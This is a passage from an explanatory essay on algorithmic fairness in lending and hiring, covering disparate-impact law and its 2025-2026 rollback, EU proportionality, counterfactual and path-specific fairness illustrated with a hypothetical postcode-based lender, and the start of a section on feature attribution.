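The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides the protected group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. The lender approves 100 of 500 group members and 400 of 500 others, so the ratio is

20% / 80% = 0.25.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Lenders often use it too, but it has never been a legal limit for credit.

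The four-fifths rule is rough even for jobs. If an employer hires 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio of the two hiring rates is 0.75, which fails the rule, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 98% of another has a ratio of 0.92 and passes, although it refuses the first group five times as often.

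The Guidelines may not last much longer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines on selection procedures, with a final rule projected for November 2026 to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent its rescission to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

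Disparate-impact claims would remain available after rescission because they rest on the statute. But rescission would remove the agencies' rule of thumb for spotting a disparity and, as the National Law Review points out, employers' standard method of proving that a test is job-related. Judges could keep using both, as they have for decades.

### Whether accurate prediction is enough

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the business necessity test offers little protection against machine learning. Under the case law and the Guidelines, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts job performance. Machine learning finds correlations that do this, so a model that predicts a legitimate target well will usually pass, even where the correlations reflect past prejudice or flawed records.

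The running example supports them. The lender earns nothing unless it uses postcode, and a statistician could truthfully testify that postcode predicts default. But all of postcode's predictive power comes from group membership, which the lender may not use. A court that considered only accuracy would accept postcode because it is a good enough substitute for group membership.

Claimants can challenge the target a model predicts, as when an employer predicts supervisors' ratings and the supervisors are biased. Or they can propose an alternative model, drawing on work by Black and colleagues on model multiplicity. If many models are about equally accurate, there will often be one with a smaller disparity, and a company that ignores it can't claim that accuracy required the larger one. In a later article, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Barocas, Pauline Kim and others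 argue that companies should have to search for such models themselves, because they have the data and the people harmed usually don't.

The savings question from the earlier version of the example is one such alternative. It increases the lender's profit and slightly narrows the disparity. Now suppose the lender could also ask whether applicants had always paid their rent on time, and that this separates them by risk just as well. The 500 with a clean record have a 5% risk, and the other 500 have a 25% risk. But 40% of group members have a clean record, compared with 25% who have savings. One unit of profit is again the profit on one repaid loan.

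| Feature used | Group members approved | Others approved | Adverse impact ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 100 |
| Savings | 25% | 75% | 0.33 | 333 |
| Rent record | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 333 |
| None (everyone accepted) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

A lender that used savings would have trouble defending that choice once someone proposed the rent record, which it could use without losing accuracy. The rent record's ratio of 0.67 is still below four-fifths, but the lender could keep using the record if nobody found a better alternative. It would not have to accept every applicant, because that would serve its business need much worse.

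Black and colleagues' reply applies much more strongly to companies with many features, because a lender whose only data is postcode has no second model of equal accuracy to switch to. Such a lender could collect a new feature, but that costs money. Moving from postcode to savings gains 233 units across 1,000 applicants, so this is worthwhile only if asking about savings and checking the answers costs less than 0.23 units per applicant. Somebody also has to decide how much accuracy a company may be asked to give up. If the answer is none, a defendant with a good statistician can often find a small difference in accuracy to justify keeping its model.

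### A college's default rate and a tenant's credit history

Two settlements in Massachusetts concerned features that were plausible predictors. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to end the state attorney general's investigation. One disputed feature was the average default rate at an applicant's college.

Earnest could have argued that the college's rate predicts repayment, and it may well do so. But the rate describes other people, including students who dropped out, whereas people who refinance their loans have typically graduated and have a salary and a payment history. A claimant could have proposed using the applicant's own salary and payment history as the alternative, and asked how much the college's rate improved the prediction once the lender knew them. Nobody had to answer, because the case never reached a judge. The attorney general also alleged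 that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and the settlement requires it to do so.

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, the disputed feature was credit history. SafeRent sells landlords a score for each prospective tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 and scored 324, below the landlord's minimum of 443. She sent references showing 16 years of paying rent on time, and the management company replied that it did not accept appeals. She and other applicants sued, alleging that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but did not account for vouchers. Under the voucher program, a public housing authority pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. According to the complaint, vouchers covered more than 73% of the rent on average.

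This was a good argument about prediction as well as fairness. Credit history might predict missed rent among tenants who pay all of it themselves, but a voucher holder who owes only a quarter of the rent has a much smaller payment to make. A score that works for tenants in general may therefore work badly for voucher holders, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this. Since voucher holders are disproportionately Black and Hispanic, the error would also produce a racial disparity.

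SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge allowed the disparate-impact claims to go ahead. The company settled the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed that for five years it would give landlords scores for voucher holders only if an outside organisation had validated the scoring for use on voucher holders.

Claimants have done worse in other courts. In the Fifth Circuit's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co.* (2019), the same Dallas non-profit challenged landlords who refused vouchers altogether. The judges upheld the dismissal because the complaint did not allege enough facts to show robust causation, so the landlords never had to explain why a voucher was relevant.

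### The case against the doctrine and the case for it

The CFPB based its 2026 credit rule mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act forbids lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. In ordinary English, that describes a lender's reason for a decision. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" people's job prospects or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied on these phrases because they refer to consequences. The credit statute has no such phrase. Congress could have added one, and it showed in 1991 that it knew how to write disparate impact into a statute.

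The opposing case starts in 1976, when Congress extended the Act and committees in both houses endorsed the "effects test" of *Griggs*. The official regulation incorporated the test from 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* stresses that Congress amended the Act several times afterwards without objecting. Its publisher, the National Consumer Law Center, is an advocacy group whose lawyers are involved in one of the suits against the rule. A textualist judge will reply that committee reports are not law and that Congress's silence proves little.

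NCLC also argues that *Griggs* interpreted the same words, "on the basis of". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because those words are Burger's, and Title VII's ban says "because of". *Inclusive Communities* provides a better textual argument. The non-profit in that case sued under two sections of the Fair Housing Act. The one on property transactions, including loans, makes it unlawful "to discriminate" because of race and has no phrase about consequences. The justices still allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act. The CFPB's reading of the credit statute is the more natural one, but a court that adopts it will have to explain why "discriminate" covers effects in a mortgage case but not in a car loan case.

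The 1991 Act settles the textual question for employment, so opponents turn to the Constitution. Their fullest argument is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the executive branch. The opinion argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear a lawsuit will adjust their decisions until the racial numbers look right, and that doing so is itself racial discrimination. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment.

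In the running example, a lender worried about the four-fifths rule could accept 69% of applicants from postcode 1 by lottery, solely to raise the ratio between the groups' approval rates. It would then approve 75% of group members and 94% of others, a ratio of 0.8, but its profit would fall from 100 units to 31.

But the procedure does not require that lottery, because a lender with a business need and no equally good alternative may keep a practice that produces a disparity. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court took the danger of quotas seriously but kept disparate impact doctrine, partly because it can expose unconscious or disguised prejudice that a search for intent would miss. *Ricci* also left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. Choosing between two equally accurate models before using either looks more like designing a test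 than discarding its results. The Office of Legal Counsel might disagree, since it regards even a neutral measure as discrimination if the aim is to change the racial balance.

The opinion keeps disparate impact as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and for that purpose it reads business necessity very generously: a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful. Any feature that predicts job performance is at least helpful, so what Barocas and Selbst worried about becomes the official position. The Office of Legal Counsel lists high school graduation among the requirements that are presumptively job-related, although Duke Power lost over that requirement. The justices in *Griggs* accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and said that this was no excuse, which weakens the Office's possible reply that Duke Power's history of segregation made intent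 likely.

The opinion also requires the claimant to prove that an alternative practice would be equally effective, including on cost, and holds that a reasonable doubt about this should favour the employer. When it quotes the statute on this point, it inserts the words "an equally effective" in brackets. Those words come from earlier Supreme Court opinions, not from Congress. Under this reading, the lender could probably keep using savings by pointing to the effort of checking rent records.

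### The law in December 2026

The opinion followed Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Neither document can repeal a statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. So far, the order and the opinion have mostly changed who will bring these claims.

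| Area | Can people still sue over disparate impact under federal law? | What federal agencies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes, under Title VII | The EEOC has decided to stop investigating such cases |
| Housing and mortgages | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation |
| Other credit | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Act | The CFPB's rule removed the effects test from 21 July 2026 |

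Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, condemned the agency's decision, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools, which can contain biases. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the agency also revoked Obama-era guidance on when employers may use a specific feature, arrest and conviction records. Private claimants can continue without the agency, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending case about hiring software, but they have to pay for their own experts.

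Under the credit rule, using a proxy is illegal only if the lender designs or applies a neutral criterion with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. The hypothetical lender would therefore not break the rule if its software had used postcode merely because it was useful for prediction.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing among other things that the CFPB had ignored substantial comments and got its analysis of costs and benefits wrong. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule remains in force while the cases continue. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so borrowers may also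 ask a court to apply the effects test in a case against a lender. For the same reason, a judge could reject the earlier interpretation that the CFPB and its predecessors held for almost 50 years.

Some states have moved the other way. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, covering jobs, housing and home loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's complaint that claimants can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show a large gap between groups. In housing and lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The association says the safest response would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. Maryland wrote protection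 against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that such effects can be unlawful there. A national lender may therefore have to justify a feature in New Jersey that it can use without explanation for a car loan elsewhere.

### Proportionality in the European Union

New Jersey allocates the burden of proof similarly to EU law. Under EU law, a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirectly discriminatory unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove this justification, including that no less harmful means would have achieved the aim. EU law has no four-fifths rule, so judges decide case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough.

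The hypothetical lender could show that avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim and that using postcodes helps achieve it. It would fail on necessity, since asking about savings works better and harms the group less. An American claimant would have to find and prove that alternative, whereas a European lender has to show that no such alternative exists, which gives it a reason to look for one before anyone sues.

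European judges can also weigh a measure's harm against its aim. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters placed out of reach in a Roma district, the Court of Justice said that even a measure with no workable alternative would be unjustified if its disadvantages were disproportionate to its aims. The American procedure has no equivalent step. If no one could find a better feature than savings, an American lender could refuse 75% of the protected group and win, while a European judge could still decide that the reduction in defaults did not justify the harm. A lender could not predict that decision, because no statute sets how many refusals are justified to prevent one default.

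## Causal relevance and counterfactual fairness

An applicant from postcode 1 may believe that the lender would have approved her if she had not belonged to the protected group. Comparing approval rates cannot settle this complaint, because it is about what caused the decision in her own case. Such a claim is hard to prove, since nobody ever sees the same applicant both inside and outside the group. Courts handle it by imagining one change to the facts. Computer scientists have expressed the same idea mathematically, but they change something so different that the two methods can give opposite answers about the same lender.

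### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII forbids employers to treat people worse "because of" their sex or race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this bars employers from firing people for being gay or transgender. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker for a county in Georgia, lost his job soon after joining a gay softball league. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, applied the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test, a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

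Gorsuch imagined a man and a woman who work for the same employer, are both attracted to men and, as far as the employer can see, differ only in sex. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. It need not be the only cause. If a collision happens because one driver ran a red light and another failed to signal a turn, both drivers caused it. In 1991 Congress made Title VII claims easier to win by letting claimants show only that a protected characteristic was a "motivating factor". The Civil Rights Act of 1866, which covers race discrimination in contracts, is stricter. A unanimous Supreme Court held in March 2020 that claimants under that Act must prove but-for causation, according to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*.

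The employers in *Bostock* raised a hypothetical that resembles deleting a column from an algorithm's data. An employer could ask gay and transgender applicants to tick a box, have someone else black out anything that revealed their sex, and reject everyone who ticked the box without knowing who was a man or a woman. Gorsuch answered with a form that has a single box for applicants who are either black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it does not know any applicant's race or religion, but has still made hiring depend on them. This reasoning does not obviously apply to the invented lender, because the box is defined by race and religion, while a postcode is only associated with group membership. Gorsuch also distinguished his cases from practices that merely have a disparate impact.

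The test also leaves open what should stay the same. Krishnamurthi and Salib's *Bostock and Conceptual Causation* describes how the justices disagreed about this. The majority described Bostock as a man attracted to men. If only his sex changes, he becomes a woman attracted to men, whom the county would have kept. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, regarded sexual orientation as a separate characteristic. On that view, Bostock was a gay man, and changing only his sex produces a gay woman, whom the county would presumably have fired too. The two sides disagreed about how to describe Bostock before changing his sex, and the test has no rule for that.

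### Inferring a person's background and recomputing the rest

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave a precise answer to the question of what stays the same: everything that the protected characteristic does not cause. Applying it requires a causal graph, together with equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. Let A be the protected characteristic, X the person's other features and Ŷ the model's output. U stands for the person's background factors, which none of the recorded variables causes. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and characteristic a, every output y and every other value a′ of the characteristic,

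P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

Ŷ[A←a′] is the output that the person would have received if A had been a′. The facts to the right of the bar are the same on both sides, so the comparison is between two versions of one person and not between two people who happen to look alike on paper. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's likely background factors from their features and characteristic.
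2. Change the characteristic.
3. Recompute everything it causes, ending with the model's output, and keep the background factors as inferred.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, adding race as a second feature solves the problem, because the model can then subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race and keep the part that reflects aggression. As with the remedies of Žliobaitė and of Pope and Sydnor, the insurer has to use race to avoid penalising people for it.

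In their main example, Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and scores on the entrance exam, the LSAT. They believed that race and sex affected both the earlier grades and the exam scores, so they could not use either directly. They built two fair models. One assumes that a hidden quantity called knowledge, which is unrelated to race or sex, influences all the grades and scores, and predicts from an estimate of it. The other treats each score as an effect of race and sex plus a personal remainder, and predicts from the remainders. If one group averaged 150 on an exam and another 155, a student with 156 would have a remainder of 6 in the first group and 1 in the second.

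| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Earlier grades and exam score only | 0.894 |
| Personal remainders | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' error was 5 or 6% higher than that of the model that used every feature. To check whether the first two models were unfair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their knowledge model was true and used it to simulate students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex hardly did, because the estimated link between sex and the scores was weak. The check helps show how the method works, but it relies on the knowledge model without testing it, so someone who rejects that model's causal graph has no reason to accept the result.

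A counterfactually fair model's predictions leave out the effects of the protected characteristic, although those effects may continue after the student enrols or the borrower takes the money. Ricardo Silva, who helped write the original paper, concedes this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He imagines a business owner whose neighbours' prejudice creates a real risk of default. Silva would like governments or charities to bear part of the loss if such a business fails. This might be a good policy, but a lender cannot adopt it alone.

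### The lender under two tests

Applying the definition to the invented lender requires an account of how people come to live where they do. Suppose that address depends on group membership and one background factor, U, which captures everything else. U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. People outside the group live in postcode 1 if their U is below 0.2, and group members live there if theirs is below 0.8. These thresholds reproduce the figures in the example.

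Suppose the lender refuses a group member who lives in postcode 1. Her address shows only that her U is below 0.8. Outside the group, she would live in postcode 1 only if her U were below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. So there is a 75% chance that she would have lived in postcode 0 and got the loan. The same calculation works for everyone else.

| Applicants | Number | What the address reveals | Chance of a different decision | Decisions changed |
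|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members, postcode 1 | 400 | U is below 0.8 | 75% | 300 |
| Group members, postcode 0 | 100 | U is at least 0.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Others, postcode 1 | 100 | U is below 0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Others, postcode 0 | 400 | U is at least 0.2 | 75% | 300 |

Changing group membership would therefore change the decision for 600 of the 1,000 applicants, or 60%.

An auditor could run a much simpler test, with no causal graph, by changing only the group label in each applicant's file and running the model again. No decision would change, because the label is not one of the model's inputs. Any model passes this test once the developer has deleted the label column, even if it uses a proxy for the label.

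Researchers often use the simple version of the counterfactual test, which changes one input and leaves the others fixed. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from an American city to forecast the next event in a case, such as a guilty plea or a jail sentence. The forecasts responded most to changes in the number of earlier cases against the defendant and less to changes in race. This is good evidence about how the model uses the race entry itself, but the test cannot show whether the number of earlier cases acts as a proxy for race, as criminal records can.

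### Berkeley and the approval of paths

The full counterfactual test has the opposite weakness, because it counts every effect of the characteristic as unfair, including some that people may find acceptable. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, and some comparisons slightly favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for the number of applicants.

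Two invented departments are enough to reproduce the totals. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, whatever their sex. If 60% of men and 37.5% of women apply to the first, the university admits

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% of men, and

0.375 × 60% + 0.625 × 20% = 35% of women.

In a causal graph, sex can affect admission directly or through the choice of department. Here the direct effect is zero, and the entire nine-point gap comes through the choice of department. Judea Pearl, who developed this way of reasoning with graphs, regards only the direct effect as discrimination. Under the basic definition of counterfactual fairness, an effect through either path is unfair.

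Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a resolving variable, meaning one that the protected characteristic influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path from the characteristic reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, since every path is suspect until somebody excuses it. From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a variable that people have labelled a proxy. The viewpoint therefore determines whether people need a reason to excuse department choice at Berkeley or a reason to condemn it.

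The definition depends on what "we accept". In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) do not think the choice of department should be excused easily. Fewer women apply to mathematics departments partly because people think of mathematics as a male subject, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see that as the problem discrimination law should address. The departments could reply that they have little control over who applies. The university has a weaker excuse, because it decides how many places each department gets.

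Path-specific fairness extends the idea by letting people approve or reject each path separately. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a college whose applicants' race affects their educational opportunities, which in turn affect how well prepared they are and how they score on an admissions test. The college may accept the effect that runs through preparation. It may reject the direct effect of opportunities on scores, which could come from access to test coaching. To check a policy, an analyst changes race only along the rejected path, leaves its effects along the others alone, and recomputes the decision. In symbols, the condition is

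E[D(Π) | W] = E[D | W],

where D is the decision, D(Π) is the decision after the change along the rejected paths Π, W is a chosen set of facts about the applicant, and E is the average over applicants who share those facts.

Someone has to decide which causal paths are acceptable, because datasets don't label them. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes a "causal fairness technician" who keeps the effects that travel along paths deemed fair. People who avoid causal graphs still make this choice. As *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out, comparing acceptance rates within departments is appropriate only if department choice is a legitimate reason for a difference.

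Once the lender asks about savings, it matters whether they count as a resolving variable. Suppose that group membership affects savings and that a single background factor determines the rest, as with postcode. Changing membership would then change half of the decisions, because a quarter of group members have savings, compared with three-quarters of others. If savings count as a resolving variable, none of this is unresolved discrimination, even though the lender still refuses 75% of the group. Legislatures sometimes settle the matter without a causal graph. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to consider income and expenses, which at least implies that these may affect the decision, whatever caused them.

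### What the constraint costs

Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what happens to the people a policy is supposed to help. If the lender may use both group membership and postcode, and wants a rule that is counterfactually fair under the story about U, then the applicants with the best chance of a loan must have the same chance as the average of their counterfactual versions in the other group. An average can equal the highest value only if every value in it is the highest, so all those versions must have the best chance too. Repeating this step extends the result to everyone else, so all applicants must have the same chance of a loan.

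The lender must therefore give all 1,000 applicants the same chance. It can accept everyone, refuse everyone or hold a lottery. With an average risk of 15%, it makes no profit in any of these cases.

In a simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues with 100,000 hypothetical college applicants, the best policies that satisfied counterfactual fairness, or fairness along the causal path they rejected, admitted everyone with the same probability, regardless of preparation. They also proved that, for almost every possible population, any policy that meets either constraint has an alternative with the same number of places that produces more graduates and a more diverse class. Every decision-maker who wants more graduates and doesn't oppose diversity would prefer that alternative.

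This result is a strong argument against using such constraints to set policy, but some people could still prefer the lottery. An applicant who would win the lottery and lose under the alternative has a reason to, and so might someone who thinks race should not influence a decision even if everyone's results improve. The need for a lottery also depends on the effects of race varying from person to person. If race lowered every score in a group by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the constraint without a lottery by using two thresholds that far apart. The law-school model based on personal remainders makes this assumption about scores, but Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare in practice.

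### Whether it reduces to equal acceptance rates

A model satisfies demographic parity if its outputs have the same distribution in every group, which for yes-or-no decisions means equal acceptance rates. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. If a model depends only on background factors that are unrelated to the protected characteristic, its outputs must have the same distribution in each group. Silva agrees for simple causal graphs, but not for more complicated ones or for path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness.

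Rosenblatt and Witter argue that any model that satisfies demographic parity is also counterfactually fair. They declare the model's output to be the background factor, which does not change when the protected characteristic changes. Silva objects that computing a number does not make it a real cause in anybody's life.

A lender can accept two groups at the same rate and still violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose it refuses group members in postcode 0 and everyone else in postcode 1. It then refuses 100 of the 500 people in each group, so both acceptance rates are 80%. Under the original assumptions about U, a refused group member in postcode 0 would also have lived there if she were outside the group, and the lender would have accepted her. In total, changing group membership would change 400 of the 1,000 decisions.

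In a different story, others still live in postcode 1 when U is below 0.2, but group members live there when U is at least 0.2. The shares are still 20% and 80%, so the records look the same. The lender now refuses everyone whose U is below 0.2, whichever group they belong to, and accepts everyone else, so changing someone's group membership never changes the decision. As Silva argued, equal acceptance rates amount to counterfactual fairness under one story but not the other.

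Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledged that they were free to choose their causal model, but their construction is still a useful warning, because a developer with the same freedom could have any model with equal acceptance rates certified as counterfactually fair. In their experiments on the law-school data, two simple methods that equalise predictions across groups had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, about as good as the causal models. But for 40 Black men chosen at random, the causal models produced very different rankings from the simple methods and from each other, so a student's rank could depend on which fairness method the school picked.

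### Is race a cause at all?

These calculations take for granted that race or sex can be a separate variable in a graph. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, denies it for race, and the later paper with Hu extends the argument to sex. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Measuring the effect of race requires changing race while the other mechanisms in the graph go on working as before.
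2. Race is not a physical trait like skin colour. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs created racial categories and gave them their meaning.
3. These social relations are therefore part of what race is, and not separate things that race causes.
4. Nobody can alter the parts of something and assume that the whole stays the same, so "the effect of race alone" has no clear meaning.
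5. To call an act discrimination is to judge it wrong in the light of what the category means, which takes a moral theory and not just a causal estimate.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to explain the fourth premise. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic. But if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. A graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" suggests that someone could remove the arrow without changing the category.

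The second premise is widely accepted, at least among academics. The fourth is easier to dispute, because the example changes a whole religion, while a lawsuit usually concerns one person. Moving a single applicant from one group to another does not change what the group means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such changes are possible, but reply that researchers collect data on individuals to learn about general relations. This is a fair answer to a social scientist, but less convincing to an applicant who only wants to know whether she would have got the loan.

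Kusner and colleagues defend calling race a cause by treating this as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible although nobody could make them all at once. Silva calls the argument that race is too complex to be a cause an "old favorite zombie". Both replies answer the older objection that nobody can manipulate a person's race, but Kohler-Hausmann explicitly sets that objection aside. Her title refers to a television sketch in which Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to see how people would treat him. She grants that such experiments are possible but objects to what people conclude from them.

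Another reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin, narrows the claim to the effect of the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. An experimenter can test this by sending employers the same CV under different names, and researchers can run a similar test on a language model. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the name also changes how an employer reads the rest of the CV, so the applications no longer differ only in perceived race. This doesn't seem to defeat a claimant's case, because a recruiter who thinks less of a degree when the name above it sounds Black is treating the candidate in the way the claimant alleges. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) nonetheless stress the importance of whether the effect of perceived race is the same thing as disparate treatment, since studies that equate the two can establish or discredit a claim of discrimination.

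Perceived race can also be hard to measure. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case in which the US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. Its expert had two observers sit in parked cars and record which passing drivers broke traffic laws and which of them looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study in 2015 because the observers had no stated standard for deciding who looked Hispanic, and the department lost.

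According to *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Sen and Wasow treat race as a cluster of components that researchers can vary separately. Researchers can also limit the claim to particular signals of race, such as a name or an accent. These versions are easier to test, but they change the result for the lender. Its software doesn't perceive anyone's group, so perceived membership has no effect, but if the signal is postcode, changing it reverses every decision. The experiment cannot show that reacting to a postcode amounts to reacting to the group, so someone has to argue for that separately.

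The objection does not undermine such narrower findings, but it does weaken the claim that group membership "caused" 60% of the lender's decisions to come out as they did, because that figure depends on a view of what is part of group membership and what merely follows from it.

### When experts draw different graphs

Whoever builds or audits a company's model usually draws the graph, but in a lawsuit each side can hire its own expert to draw one. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) points out that path-specific methods assume the graph is known. The invented lender's records fit all of the following assumptions equally well.

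| Assumption about address | Decisions that would change with group membership |
|---|---|
| An earlier event explains both membership and address | 0% |
| Membership affects address through the original story about U | 60% |
| Membership affects address, and life in each group involves a separate, unrelated draw of U | 68% |
| Membership affects address, and everyone would live in the other postcode | 100% |

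More records would not help to choose between them. Assigning people to groups at random, if it were possible, would confirm or rule out the first row, but nobody could tell the other three apart because each person would still live in only one group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are generally impossible to refute, even with experimental data. Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that, even after people agree on which variables are resolving, no statistic based on the recorded data can always reveal whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, because two different graphs can produce the same data. Their proof relies on some effects cancelling out exactly. This would be rare in nature, but they point out that it can easily happen when developers design a model to cancel them.

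Experts who agree on the causal graph may still disagree about which kind of counterfactual to use. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria based on a different kind from the one Kusner and colleagues use, and reports that on the law-school data the two kinds can lead to different choices of model.

The disagreement over causal models is sometimes smaller than it looks. Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once, or calculating bounds. For the lender, the shares of the two groups living in postcode 1 differ by 60 percentage points. If group membership accounts for that whole difference, changing membership must change at least 60% of the decisions, whichever equations the model uses, so a judge would not need to choose between a model that gives 60% and one that gives 68%. The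 important question is whether membership affects address at all, and a historian who knows how landlords and banks treated the group may be a better witness on that than a statistician.

An applicant who sues under the 1866 Act bears the burden of proof throughout the lawsuit, so she loses if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced.

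## What feature attribution can show about a model

An expert can find out whether a model uses an input without a causal graph, by changing the input and running the model again. But a commercial scoring model may have hundreds of inputs, and the effect of changing one often depends on the values of the others. Feature attribution methods reduce these effects to one number per feature. Two common methods for models that take a table of features are permutation importance and Shapley values.

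Both are simple enough to work out by hand for the invented lender. Suppose the lender's model now receives the group label as a second input but ignores it. It still forecasts a default risk of 18% for everyone in postcode 1 and 12% for everyone in postcode 0.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance uses the same shuffling test as model reliance, which Fisher and colleagues calculated for COMPAS. An analyst shuffles one column of the data, leaves the other columns and the model unchanged, and measures how much the error grows. Permutation importance is that increase, usually averaged over several shuffles, while model reliance expresses the change as a ratio. For the lender, shuffling postcodes raises the error from 0.1266 to 0.1284, so the importance of postcode is 0.0018. Shuffling group labels doesn't change the error, so their importance is zero.

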